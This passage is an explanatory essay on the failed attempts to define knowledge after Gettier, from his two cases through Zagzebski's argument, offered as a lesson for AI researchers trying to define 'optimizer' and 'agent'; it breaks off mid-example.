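# What the failed definitions of knowledge after Gettier suggest about defining optimization and agency

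## Analysis by definition and counterexample, and Gettier's two cases

In the analysis of knowledge, epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, try to define what it takes for a person to know something, without exceptions. In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the American philosopher Edmund Gettier gave two short stories that nearly all epistemologists since have thought refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Epistemologists spent the following decades repairing the definition and finding counterexamples to the repairs, and no version has won general acceptance. Artificial intelligence researchers who want exact definitions of "optimizer" and "agent" now test their proposals on awkward cases in much the same way. Some of them think the history of attempts to define "knowledge" is a reason to expect that these attempts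 will fail too.

### What an analysis claims

An analysis of a concept gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under it, stated in other, preferably more basic, terms. In the textbook example, someone is a bachelor if and only if he is a man and is unmarried. "If and only if" means that nobody who lacks either condition is a bachelor and that anybody who meets both is one.

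A counterexample can show that a definition's conditions are not sufficient or that they are not all necessary. Suppose we define a bachelor as an unmarried adult. An unmarried woman meets that definition but is not a bachelor, so the conditions are not sufficient. Now suppose we define a bachelor as an unmarried man under forty. A single man of sixty is a bachelor but doesn't meet that definition, so being under forty is not necessary. Even the textbook definition, "an unmarried man", is open to question, because many people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor. A defender can insist that the Pope is a bachelor, though an odd one to mention, or can add a condition about being free to marry. Philosophers have repeatedly defended definitions of knowledge in both ways.

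The cases can be imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains that an analysis has to hold in every possible case, so a definition can fit every actual instance and still fail. Suppose every bachelor alive, and nobody else, owned a red umbrella. "Owner of a red umbrella" would then pick out exactly the right people, but it wouldn't explain what a bachelor is, and a bachelor without a red umbrella would still be possible. In the method of cases, philosophers describe a possible situation, ask whether the concept applies to it, and compare the answer with what follows from the definition. This makes definitions easy to refute, since one clear counterexample is enough, however many other cases the definition gets right.

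A definition that gets every possible case right may still fall short of an analysis. Some philosophers want to know what knowledge consists of, as a chemist might ask of a sample. Others want to describe the structure of people's concept of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many epistemologists never specify which of these they are after. They have been able to leave it open because either kind of analysis must at least fit the cases, and most refutations have relied on cases.

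### Justified true belief

The definition that Gettier attacked usually goes by the initials JTB. It concerns knowing that something is so, as opposed to knowing a person or a city. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. S is justified in believing P.

The first condition, truth, is needed because nobody can know a falsehood. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. The second, belief, reflects the thought that a person who has no view on a matter, or the wrong view, does not know the truth about it. The third, justification, excludes lucky guesses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. A belief is "justified" in this sense if it has good support, even if the believer has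 never argued for it. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend the claim.

A well-known objection to the second condition denies that belief is necessary for knowledge. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man, called Albert in the Encyclopedia's version, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing. Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it, but does not believe it. Later survey work by Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that many ordinary speakers react as Radford did. Defenders of the belief condition reply either that Albert believes the date without realizing it, or that so hesitant an answer is not knowledge. The dispute remains open, but it has damaged JTB much less than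 Gettier's attack on sufficiency did.

### The job and the Ford

Gettier began by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if Smith is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and Smith deduces Q from P and accepts Q for that reason, then Smith is justified in believing Q.

In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. By the second assumption, he is justified in believing this. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, which he has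 not counted. His belief is therefore both true and justified. Yet he does not seem to know it, since his evidence concerns the coins in Jones's pocket and the belief is true because of the coins in his own.

In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks three cities at random (Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk) and for each forms the claim that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in that city. An "or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is, so all three claims follow from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. Smith sees this and accepts them all. In fact, Jones has sold his Ford and is driving a rental car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The Barcelona claim is true, and Smith believes it with justification,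 but again it seems wrong to say he knows it.

The two stories work the same way. Smith starts from a justified but false belief and deduces something weaker from it, which can then be true in a way he never considered. Both stories depend on both assumptions. If only true beliefs could be justified, Smith's starting belief would not be justified. If justification did not carry over from the belief about Jones to what Smith deduces from it, his conclusion would not be justified. A philosopher who wants to save JTB can therefore deny either assumption, but each denial has a drawback. Denying the first means demanding evidence that rules out error altogether, which people hardly ever have. Denying the second means accepting that a careful reasoner can start from a justified belief, make no mistake, and end up with an unjustified one.

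Gettier pointed out that the same stories can be adapted to refute Roderick Chisholm's definition, which required "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer's, which required "the right to be sure". He did not suggest a replacement. Philosophers now use the term "Gettier case" for any case of justified true belief that people judge not to be knowledge because the belief is true by luck.

### JTB before 1963

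Historians have discredited most of the usual story that philosophers from Plato onward took knowledge to be justified true belief (JTB) until Gettier overturned the tradition. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, studied nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Several philosophers of the period thought that nobody could define it. They took knowing to be an act in which the mind grasps its object directly, and so a different thing from believing, whereas later philosophers treated knowledge as a superior grade of belief. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher A. D. Woozley still called this separation of knowledge from belief the traditional view and traced it to Plato, whom later textbooks would credit with originating JTB.

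Verhaegh traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. In a 1947 lecture, Ayer proposed that a person knows something when it is true, there is good evidence for it, and the person has certain dispositions (tendencies to act and answer in certain ways). Norman Malcolm, an American at Cornell who had studied in Cambridge, showed how to test such proposals on invented cases. In a 1952 paper, he imagined friends wondering whether a gorge will have water in it. One believes for no particular reason that it will, and it does. We would say that this friend was right, but not that the friend knew. If the friend had a reason, such as rain three days ago, we are inclined to say "knew". Malcolm concluded that having a reason is a necessary condition. In another pair of cases, the friend saw water flowing there that morning, and the cases differ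 only in whether the gorge has since run dry. Knowledge and mere belief can thus differ only in truth, which makes it natural to treat knowledge as belief plus something.

In 1952 Gilbert Ryle remarked that there was "quite a vogue" for defining knowledge as true belief with reasons. Gettier trained in this setting, taking his doctorate at Cornell, where Malcolm directed the graduate program. He named Malcolm as the dominant influence on his development.

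Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, proposes that until about 1950 virtually all Western philosophers held a stricter view than JTB, on which knowledge requires a mark that only true beliefs can bear and that an attentive person can always recognize. Gettier's cases are not counterexamples to that view, because Smith's beliefs bear no such mark. But few beliefs do, so the view implies that people know very little. Dutant offers this history as a broad hypothesis, and it may well be too simple. The evidence that JTB was a recent definition is firmer. Chisholm presented his version as a suggestion in 1957, but was calling it "common" by 1966 and "traditional" by 1977.

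Stories like Gettier's are much older than 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, written around 770, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. He used the example to show that a true belief can fall short of knowledge but, as Dutant observes, did not add that the belief was justified. Such cases became refutations only once there was an explicit three-part definition of knowledge to refute.

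Philosophers have therefore been trying to define knowledge by necessary and sufficient conditions in this form for about eighty years, rather than the well over two thousand since Plato. They did most of this work in the late twentieth century. Their attempts have still failed many times, but these are the failures of one research community over a few generations.

### Why some AI researchers want definitions

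Agent foundations is the branch of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical understanding of agents, goals and optimization; alignment research as a whole tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Roughly, an optimizer is something that steers the world toward a particular kind of outcome, and an agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. These descriptions are good enough for conversation but too vague to use in a theorem, and researchers in this field want to prove things, for instance about the conditions under which training produces a system with goals of its own. The descriptions are not much use for inspection either, since anyone who looks inside a trained network for an optimizer has to know what would count as finding one. So researchers propose definitions, and colleagues answer with a system that meets the definition but is plainly not an optimizer, or with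 an obvious optimizer that fails it. The likeness to epistemology is limited, because epistemologists mostly wanted to capture a concept that people already had, while a researcher in agent foundations may be content with a new one that is useful for their work.

### Three things "convergence" could mean

Whether the history of defining "knowledge" is a bad sign depends on what would have counted as success. One way a series of definitions might converge is by agreement, where the people who work on the subject settle on one definition and stop looking for another. This has not happened with knowledge. But agreement is a fact about a community, and it can come too early. Ryle's "vogue" of 1952 was agreement of a sort, on a definition that failed eleven years later.

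Convergence can also mean *shrinking error*, where each definition goes wrong on fewer cases than the one before, and the remaining cases are more remote from ordinary life. Nobody can count possible cases, so "fewer" has to mean something like "rarer in practice" or "more contrived". Repairs can also trade one kind of error for another. A definition can include cases that aren't knowledge, which are counterexamples to sufficiency, or exclude cases that are, which are counterexamples to necessity. Adding a condition can't create new counterexamples to sufficiency, because it never lets in more cases. But it can create new counterexamples to necessity, just as "under forty" excluded the bachelor of sixty, so a long series of added conditions doesn't prove that the definitions are improving.

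By this standard, JTB may have been nearly adequate from the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* considers the suggestion that the definition is perhaps almost correct, since Gettier situations are rare in practice. It replies that until we can say what sets a Gettier situation apart, we do not understand what makes an ordinary situation ordinary, and so do not understand why knowledge is present there either. That is a good answer for someone who wants to understand knowledge, but it has much less force against someone who only wants a rule that is seldom wrong.

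The last sense is *growing knowledge*, in which people learn more and more about a subject without ever reaching a final definition. Gettier's paper is an example. It left philosophers without a definition, but they learned from it that a belief can be true and well supported even though its support is unrelated to its truth. Most of them still accept that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification, and a person can be right about those three requirements without knowing what a fourth might be, or whether there is one.

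## Thirty years of repairs to the definition of knowledge

The first repair appeared in December 1963, six months after Gettier's paper, and two philosophers published counterexamples to it in October 1964. Epistemologists continued in this way for about thirty years, adding a fourth condition to justified true belief or replacing justification with something else. Robert Shope surveyed this work in his 1983 book *The Analysis of Knowing*, which Hazlett (2014), in *The maturation of the Gettier problem*, calls the definitive account of the period. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hundreds of articles and book sections extended Gettier's idea, so this section describes only the most influential repairs.

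Most of the repairs were either too weak, because their conditions were not sufficient for knowledge, or too strong, because they excluded some knowledge, and several were both.

### No false grounds

Michael Clark proposed that a person knows something only if all their grounds for believing it are true, as are the grounds for those grounds, and so on. This excludes both of Gettier's cases from knowledge. Smith's belief about the ten coins rests on the false belief that Jones will get the job, and his belief about Barcelona rests on the false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

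John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat replied that the condition is too weak. In their story Brown, whom Smith knows to be honest and reliable, tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day Jones sells the Ford and buys a Volkswagen, and an hour later he wins another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford. He is right, and what Brown told him was true, but he does not know that Jones owns a Ford. Alvin Goldman pointed out in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) that Clark had an answer. Smith presumably also believes that Jones now owns a Ford because he owned one the day before, and that belief is false.

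Keith Lehrer's 1965 objection, that the condition is too strong, was harder to answer. Suppose Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that two colleagues, Jones and Brown, each own one. He is right about Jones, but Brown doesn't own a Ford, so one of Smith's grounds is false. He still clearly knows that someone in the office owns a Ford.

Clark's defenders can amend the condition so that a false ground rules out knowledge only if the belief depends on it. Turri's *In Gettier's wake* tests the amended version on Bill, who is wondering whether Monica will wear a scarlet dress. He sees her, takes the dress to be indigo and concludes that it isn't scarlet. The dress is in fact ultramarine. Bill seems to know that it isn't scarlet, although he inferred this from a falsehood. A defender can answer that Bill also believes the dress is some shade of blue, and that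 this true belief would support his conclusion without the false one.

Other cases involve no obvious inference. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sits in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by sight, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. If he simply sees "a dog" and infers nothing, his belief doesn't rest on a false ground. One could reply that he assumes the thing in front of him is a dog, and that this unspoken assumption counts as a false ground. But if unspoken assumptions count, the condition may again be too strong, because people make a great many of them. Goldman imagines someone who relies on seventeen background assumptions, one of them false, when the other sixteen would have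 been enough. That person can still have knowledge.

### No defeating truths

Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, traced the problem to facts that the believer is unaware of. If evidence E justifies a belief, a truth F *defeats* that justification when E and F together no longer justify the belief. Knowledge is then justified true belief whose justification no truth defeats. Smith does not know the Barcelona claim, because he would lose his reason for believing it if he learned that Jones owns no Ford. The same goes for his belief about the coins if he learned that Jones won't get the job. The condition also gives the right answer about James, who would lose his justification if he learned about the robot. Smith's belief about the office still counts as knowledge, since learning that Brown has no Ford would leave him with good evidence about Jones.

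Some defeating truths are misleading. Lehrer and Paxson described a witness who sees Tom Grabit, a man he recognizes, steal a library book by hiding it under his coat. The witness knows that Tom took the book. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. But she is a pathological liar and John does not exist. If the witness learned only that she had said this, which is true, he would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. The simple definition therefore implies that he does not know it. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, credits Gilbert Harman with showing that for almost any belief, some truth would undermine its justification, so the simple definition would imply that people have little or no knowledge.

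Lehrer and Paxson responded by counting a truth as a defeater only if the person was justified in believing it to be false. Smith was justified in rejecting the claim that Jones owns no Ford, so that claim still defeats his justification. The witness had no opinion about what Mrs. Grabit might have said, so her story does not defeat his justification. But suppose the witness has good reason to think that she has said nothing about Tom. Her lie then becomes a defeater, and the witness loses his knowledge because he is better informed about the family.

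Another version lets a further truth cancel the defeater. On this version, the fact that Mrs. Grabit is a liar restores the witness's justification, so he knows after all. Turri shows that this brings back the original problem. In Gettier's case, the fact that Jones owns no Ford defeats Smith's justification for believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But the further truth that Brown is in Barcelona entails that belief by itself, so adding it to Smith's evidence restores his justification, and he would count as knowing. A defender could exclude further truths that establish the conclusion by themselves, but that would add another clause to the definition for others to test.

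According to *On Lehrer's Solution to the Gettier Problem*, the version Lehrer defended from the mid-1980s requires a belief to remain justified when we delete the errors among the person's other beliefs or replace them with truths. He changed the proposal again in 2000.

### The causal condition and the barn façades

Goldman argued in 1967 that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true did not help cause the belief. Brown's being in Barcelona did not help cause Smith's belief about Barcelona, and neither Smith's own coins nor his coming appointment helped cause his belief about the coins. Under Goldman's definition, which he restricted to empirical knowledge, a person knows P if and only if the fact that P has an "appropriate" causal connection with the person's belief in P. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and causal chains that the person reconstructs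 correctly by well-supported inferences.

He illustrated the definition with a volcano. A man finds solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from that eruption, he knows that the mountain erupted. Suppose instead that someone removed all the lava after the eruption, and a century later another person, who knew nothing about the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if there had been one. The man's conclusion is still true and his evidence looks the same, but the eruption did not cause his belief, so he does not know that the mountain erupted.

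To know something, a person must also correctly reconstruct the causal chain that led to the belief. In one example, a reporter sees an event, but a misprint turns the newspaper's account into a denial that it happened, and a careless reader overlooks the word "not". A causal chain connects the event to the reader's true belief, but the reader lacks knowledge because the chain did not run as the reader supposes.

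On Goldman's definition, the fact can instead share a common cause with the belief. If a friend tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, his intention causes both your belief and his trip. This allows for knowledge of the future without making causes run backward in time. The definition also improves on Clark's. Smith does not know that Jones has a Ford in the raffle case, because Jones's owning a Ford yesterday did not cause him to win one. In the office case, Smith does know, because the causal connection through Jones is enough even if Smith is wrong about Brown.

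Goldman also dropped the requirement that people be able to state their evidence. Many people know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 but have forgotten where they learned it. On his view, memory preserves their knowledge even after they forget the evidence for it.

Turri objects to a simple version of the causal condition by imagining a farmer who disguises a dog as a sheep because there is a sheep in the field. A passer-by sees the dog and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The sheep caused this belief, by way of the farmer, but the passer-by doesn't know that there is a sheep there. Goldman's full definition can exclude this case, since the passer-by doesn't see the sheep and wouldn't correctly reconstruct the farmer's part in causing the belief. The definition then depends heavily on which causal connections are "appropriate", and Goldman deliberately left that list open.

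In 1976 Goldman published the case that defeated his own definition. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son when he clearly sees a real barn and calls it a barn. He does not know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. If one of those had stood in the barn's place, he would have called it a barn too. Most people will say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn until they hear about the façades, and then hesitate. Yet the barn causes his belief in the ordinary way. "My old causal analysis cannot handle the problem either," Goldman wrote. Clark's condition does not help, because Henry has not relied on any falsehood about the object he sees.

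Goldman now proposed that a person knows P only if they can tell the actual situation apart from every *relevant* alternative in which P is false. The façades make it a relevant alternative that Henry is looking at a façade, and he could not tell the difference. The proposal leaves open which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asked what we should say if the only façades were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single façade that was now gone. He officially stayed neutral, but he was attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" does not settle which alternatives are relevant, and that speakers take more or fewer of them seriously depending on what they have been thinking about. On that view there may be no complete rule to find.

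### Reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) turned to justification itself. He wanted to state when a belief is justified without using terms such as "evident" or "good grounds", which would assume what he was trying to explain. He argued that any adequate account must consider what caused the belief. In one of his examples, Humperdink learns from a bogus logician that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true, and he believes one such statement because of this rule. One of its parts is "I exist". A person must exist to believe anything, so anyone who believes the statement is right, but Humperdink's belief is not justified because he reached it in a bad way.

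Goldman therefore proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest corresponding definition of knowledge, a true belief formed by a reliable process. This definition suits anyone who wants to say that animals know things. Fred Dretske, who defended a related view, wanted to allow that a frog or his dog could know something without being able to reason about its evidence.

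Whether the definition handles Gettier's cases depends on how one describes the process. What Smith did can be described as "believing what a company president says about hiring", which may well be reliable, or as "deducing conclusions from false beliefs", which is not. Critics call this the generality problem. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, lists it among the three most important difficulties for the theory. Another is that if someone had a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so, many philosophers would deny that the resulting beliefs were justified.

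The barn façades also count against the simple definition, since Henry's eyesight is reliable in general. The best reply is to use Goldman's stricter notion of reliability from 1976, which requires a process to also avoid false beliefs in relevant situations that did not occur. Henry's way of identifying barns fails that test in a district full of façades. But the definition then again needs an account of which situations are relevant.

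### Sensitivity

In 1981 Robert Nozick built the idea of what would have happened directly into the definition. Dretske and others had published similar proposals about ten years earlier, but Nozick's became the best known. A person S knows P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe P;
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

Conditions 3 and 4 are counterfactuals, statements about how things would be in other circumstances. Condition 3, called *sensitivity*, requires that S not believe P in the situations that are most like the actual one except that P is false. Condition 4 requires that S still believe P after small changes in the situation that leave P true.

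The beliefs in Gettier's cases fail condition 3. If Brown had not been in Barcelona, the Barcelona claim would have been false and Smith would still have believed it. Likewise, if Smith had had nine coins in his pocket, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten. Henry's belief also fails if, without the barn, a façade would have stood in its place.

Nozick saw that the conditions were too strong. A grandmother sees her grandson visiting, in good health, and so knows he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was well, and she would have believed them. To count her as knowing, Nozick required that the method of forming the belief stay the same. If her grandson were not well and she judged by looking at him, she would not believe he was. The revised condition gives the right answer, but it requires a way to decide what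 counts as the same method, which is the generality problem in another form.

Saul Kripke's red barn objection, published in 2011 but in circulation since the 1980s, shows that under Nozick's conditions Henry can know he is seeing a red barn without knowing he is seeing a barn. Suppose all the façades in Henry's district are green, all the real barns are red, and Henry has no idea that color matters. He looks at a real barn and believes it is a red barn. This belief is sensitive because he would not have held it if no red barn had been there, since any façade would have been green. His belief that there is a barn there is not sensitive, because a green façade would have fooled him.

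Sensitivity gives similar results in cases without façades. George knows that he has hands, and if he had lost them he would have noticed. But if he were handless and a demon were deceiving him into thinking he had hands, he would still believe that no demon was deceiving him. So, according to the sensitivity condition, George knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose called such combinations "abominable conjunctions", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they are the main reason most epistemologists now reject sensitivity.

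Nozick accepted that a person can know one thing, see that another follows from it, and fail to know the other. He thought this explained why skeptical arguments about demons seem strong even though people know ordinary facts. This is a serious reply about demons, but it is less attractive for the red barn, which involves nothing so remote from ordinary life. Sensitivity still has defenders. Adams argues in *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* that many supposed refutations of such theories are mistaken, and *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* develops a new version close to Dretske's.

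### Safety

Some philosophers had tried to rule out luck directly. In 1968 Peter Unger proposed that a person knows P if and only if it is not at all accidental that they are right about P. But someone who learns a fact from an encyclopedia they won in a raffle still knows that fact, even though they were lucky to get the book. An exact definition therefore has to specify which kind of luck prevents knowledge.

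Ernest Sosa's answer in 1999 was a condition called *safety*. Sensitivity requires that S would not believe P if P were false, whereas safety requires that P would not be false if S believed it. A belief in P is therefore safe if P is true in all nearby situations in which S believes it, where "nearby" means that they could easily have come about. Sosa held that a belief can be safe without being sensitive, because counterfactuals don't follow the rule of ordinary logic that "if not A, then not B" is equivalent to "if B, then A". In 2005, Duncan Pritchard developed safety as an account of the luck that knowledge excludes.

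The beliefs in Gettier's examples are unsafe, since Brown could easily have been in another city and Smith could easily have had nine coins. Henry's belief that he sees a barn is also unsafe, since he could easily have been looking at a façade. George's belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe, because no such demon exists in any situation that could easily have come about. Safety thus avoids the worst result of Nozick's definition while keeping its successes. It still has the red barn problem, because Henry's belief that he sees a *red* barn counts as safe even though his belief that he sees a barn does not, unless the condition also covers other mistakes he could easily have made in forming beliefs the same way. This wider condition also excludes lucky guesses in mathematics, which the simple definition counts as safe because a mathematical truth could not have been false.

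The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case from Juan Comesaña (2005) that is meant to show that safety is too strong. Judy is giving guests correct directions to a Halloween party, but the host wants to avoid Michael and will move the party if Judy sees him. One guest nearly came in a very realistic Michael costume but wore something else, and Judy told him where the party was. He seems to know where it is, though his belief could easily have been false, because the party would have moved if he had worn the costume. Defenders can reply that the situation in which he wears it is not near in the relevant respect, but they must then say which respects are relevant. Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge requires safety but cannot be analyzed, thinks that one may have to decide whether someone knows before deciding whether their belief is safe, which would mean that safety can't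 help to define knowledge.

Turri's main case against safety is meant to show that it is too weak. Shep again sees a dog disguised as a sheep, but this dog appears to him only when there is a real sheep nearby, and it keeps away anything else that might mislead him. His belief that there is a sheep nearby is now reliable, sensitive and safe. Turri thinks it would be surprising if Shep knew in this case but not when the dog is an ordinary one. The judgment that Shep doesn't know is less secure here than in Gettier's cases, because a person who reads a thermometer also learns about one thing by looking at another, and one could say that the dog has become a good sheep detector. Shep, however, has no idea that he is using a detector. Sosa himself later put the believer's competence at the center of his definition.

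| Condition | Case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| All grounds are true | Two Fords in the office | Too strong |
| All grounds are true | Robot dog | Too weak, if James infers nothing |
| No truth defeats the justification | Tom Grabit's mother | Too strong |
| The fact is causally connected with the belief | Barn façades | Too weak |
| A reliable process formed the belief | Barn façades | Too weak |
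| Sensitivity, before Nozick's revision | Grandmother | Too strong |
| Sensitivity, after Nozick's revision | Red barn | Too weak for "red barn" |
| Safety | Halloween party | Too strong |
| Safety | Dog that appears only near sheep | Too weak |

### Whether the definitions converged

The later definitions kept some of the earlier gains. Hazlett divides Gettier cases into three kinds. In the first, a person reasons from a false premise, as in Gettier's own stories. In the second, something other than the fact causes the belief, as with the disguised sheep. In the third, unusual surroundings could easily have led the person astray, as with the barn façades. Clark designed his condition for the first kind. Goldman's causal condition handles the first two but not the third. Sensitivity and safety give the expected answer in the usual versions of all three.

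However, later definitions were not always better. The simple 1969 condition that no truth defeats the justification already handled all three standard examples. Ten years later, the simplest reliabilist definition failed on the façades and gave no clear answer about Gettier's own cases. The 1969 condition did well on these examples because it was so strict, but its strictness also excluded a great deal of ordinary knowledge. In all the standard examples someone lacks knowledge, so a definition can handle every one of them just by being very strict.

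The evidence that the counterexamples became more remote is also mixed. The cases meant to show that a definition is too weak grow more contrived. Gettier used a rental car and a coincidence, Goldman a district of papier-mâché barns, and Turri a dog that follows a man about and protects him from error. But many of the cases meant to show that a definition is too strong are quite ordinary. Families hide illness from grandmothers, people often rely on a few false assumptions that make no difference, and misleading testimony that a person never hears is common. George's problem for sensitivity arises for anyone who knows they have hands. So there is reasonable evidence that the definitions came to include fewer realistic cases of luck, and much weaker evidence that their total error shrank.

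Some epistemologists do not regard the barn façades as a genuine Gettier case. If Henry does know that he is looking at a barn, then Goldman gave up the causal condition for a bad reason, and later definitions that exclude Henry's belief are wrong to do so. This is one form of the charge of overfitting.

Philosophers never agreed on a repair. Goldman abandoned his causal requirement within nine years, and most epistemologists now reject sensitivity. The broader idea that knowledge depends on what would happen in other possible situations is still popular, but its supporters disagree about which situations count. Doubts about the whole effort grew in the 1990s, particularly after Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that any condition a false belief can meet will allow new Gettier cases. Hazlett describes a movement away from conceptual analysis in this century.

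The case that philosophers learned from these failures is stronger. *Post-Gettier Epistemology (2019)*, a chapter in a Cambridge history of philosophy, argues that failed analyses teach philosophers a lot and push them into original thinking about the concept, though it grants that ever more clever counterexamples can look like a contest to eliminate rival definitions. The record supports this. Before these exchanges, few philosophers had reason to separate the evidence a person can cite from the process that produced the belief, or to ask whether façades that Henry never sees can affect what he knows. The case of Mrs. Grabit's lie showed that a fact can leave a person's knowledge intact even if learning it would undermine their evidence. George's demon showed how differently sensitivity and safety behave, although they look like two ways of stating the same idea.

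A skeptic can answer that these are discoveries about the consequences of definitions, and that many depend on judgments about odd cases. But some discoveries about consequences are lasting results, such as the finding that if knowledge requires sensitivity, a person can know that something is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn. That holds whatever one thinks Henry knows. Some of the proposals also proved useful for other questions. Goldman's reliable processes did not close the gap that Gettier had found, but they gave philosophers a theory of justification that epistemologists still debate, one that does not require believers to be able to defend their beliefs.

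## Zagzebski's argument that fallible conditions always admit Gettier cases

In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), published thirty years after Gettier's paper, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that the repairs kept failing because nearly all of them relied on a fallible condition. Such a condition makes a belief likely to be true, but a false belief can still meet it. She described a recipe for turning any false belief that meets the condition into a counterexample. If the recipe always works, no fallible condition could have ended the series of counterexamples.

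### The recipe

Let X stand for whatever a definition adds to true belief. X might be justification, a reliable process or a long list of conditions. Many philosophers use Alvin Plantinga's word *warrant* for whatever it is that really does turn true belief into knowledge, so each definition is a proposal about what warrant is. Zagzebski's argument goes as follows:

1. Knowledge is true belief plus X.
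2. X is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it, so a belief can meet X and still be false.
3. Take a false belief that meets X. Since X normally leads to the truth, the belief is false because of bad luck.
4. Now change the story so that the belief is true because of a piece of good luck that has nothing to do with X.
5. The belief is true and still meets X, so the definition counts it as knowledge.
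6. But the belief is true only by luck, so it is not knowledge.

The definition's conditions are therefore not sufficient. In Gettier's second case, X is justification. Smith is unlucky that Jones does not own a Ford, despite excellent evidence that he does, and lucky that Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Neither fact affects how well Smith reasoned.

Each earlier counterexample targeted a particular definition, whereas this recipe works for any X that a false belief can meet. A philosopher who adds a fourth condition to justified true belief only changes what X stands for. If a false belief can meet the new X, Zagzebski can start again from that belief.

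### Mary and her husband's brother

Zagzebski directs her main example at Plantinga's theory, which he had published the year before. Plantinga held that a belief has warrant when the believer's faculties are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design that successfully aims at truth. He thought Gettier cases arise from a small mismatch between a person's faculties and the situation. Zagzebski therefore needed a case in which the faculties work as well as usual and the surroundings are normal.

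Mary has good but imperfect eyesight. From fifteen feet away, in dim light, she sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes her husband is in the living room. She has often formed this belief in the same way and has almost always been right. This time the man is her husband's brother, who looks a lot like him and who Mary has reason to believe is in Australia. Nobody is trying to fool her, and she is as attentive as on other evenings. Her belief is false, but it has as much warrant as it usually does.

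Zagzebski then adds the good luck. Mary's husband is also sitting in the living room, out of her sight. Her belief is now true, and her eyesight and evidence are unchanged, but she does not know that he is there.

Plantinga could answer that Mary was a little careless, so her belief lacks the warrant that knowledge requires. But she was no more careless than usual, so this answer would imply that she also lacks knowledge on ordinary evenings. Zagzebski adds that her argument does not depend on Mary's case, because any theory on which warrant doesn't guarantee truth must allow some warranted false belief, and the recipe can begin with that belief. Plantinga eventually gave way and added a clause to ensure that no false belief has enough warrant for knowledge, as Daniel Howard-Snyder, Frances Howard-Snyder and Neil Feit report in *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (2003).

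### Dr. Jones and virus X

The strong form of the no-defeaters condition requires that no truth would destroy the person's justification if added to their evidence. This condition escapes the recipe at step 2, but only because it guarantees truth. If P is false, then "P is false" is itself a truth, and nobody who added it to their evidence would still be justified in believing P. As the case of Tom Grabit's mother showed, the condition can also rule out ordinary knowledge because of misleading truths that nobody has heard.

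If a supporter weakens the condition, for example by counting only contrary evidence that the person could have obtained, a false belief can meet it. In Zagzebski's example, Dr. Jones believes that her patient Smith has virus X. He has all the symptoms, which fit no other known virus, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against X. All her evidence is true, and she cannot get significant evidence against the diagnosis. But the diagnosis is wrong. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and Smith's unusual biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an infection long ago.

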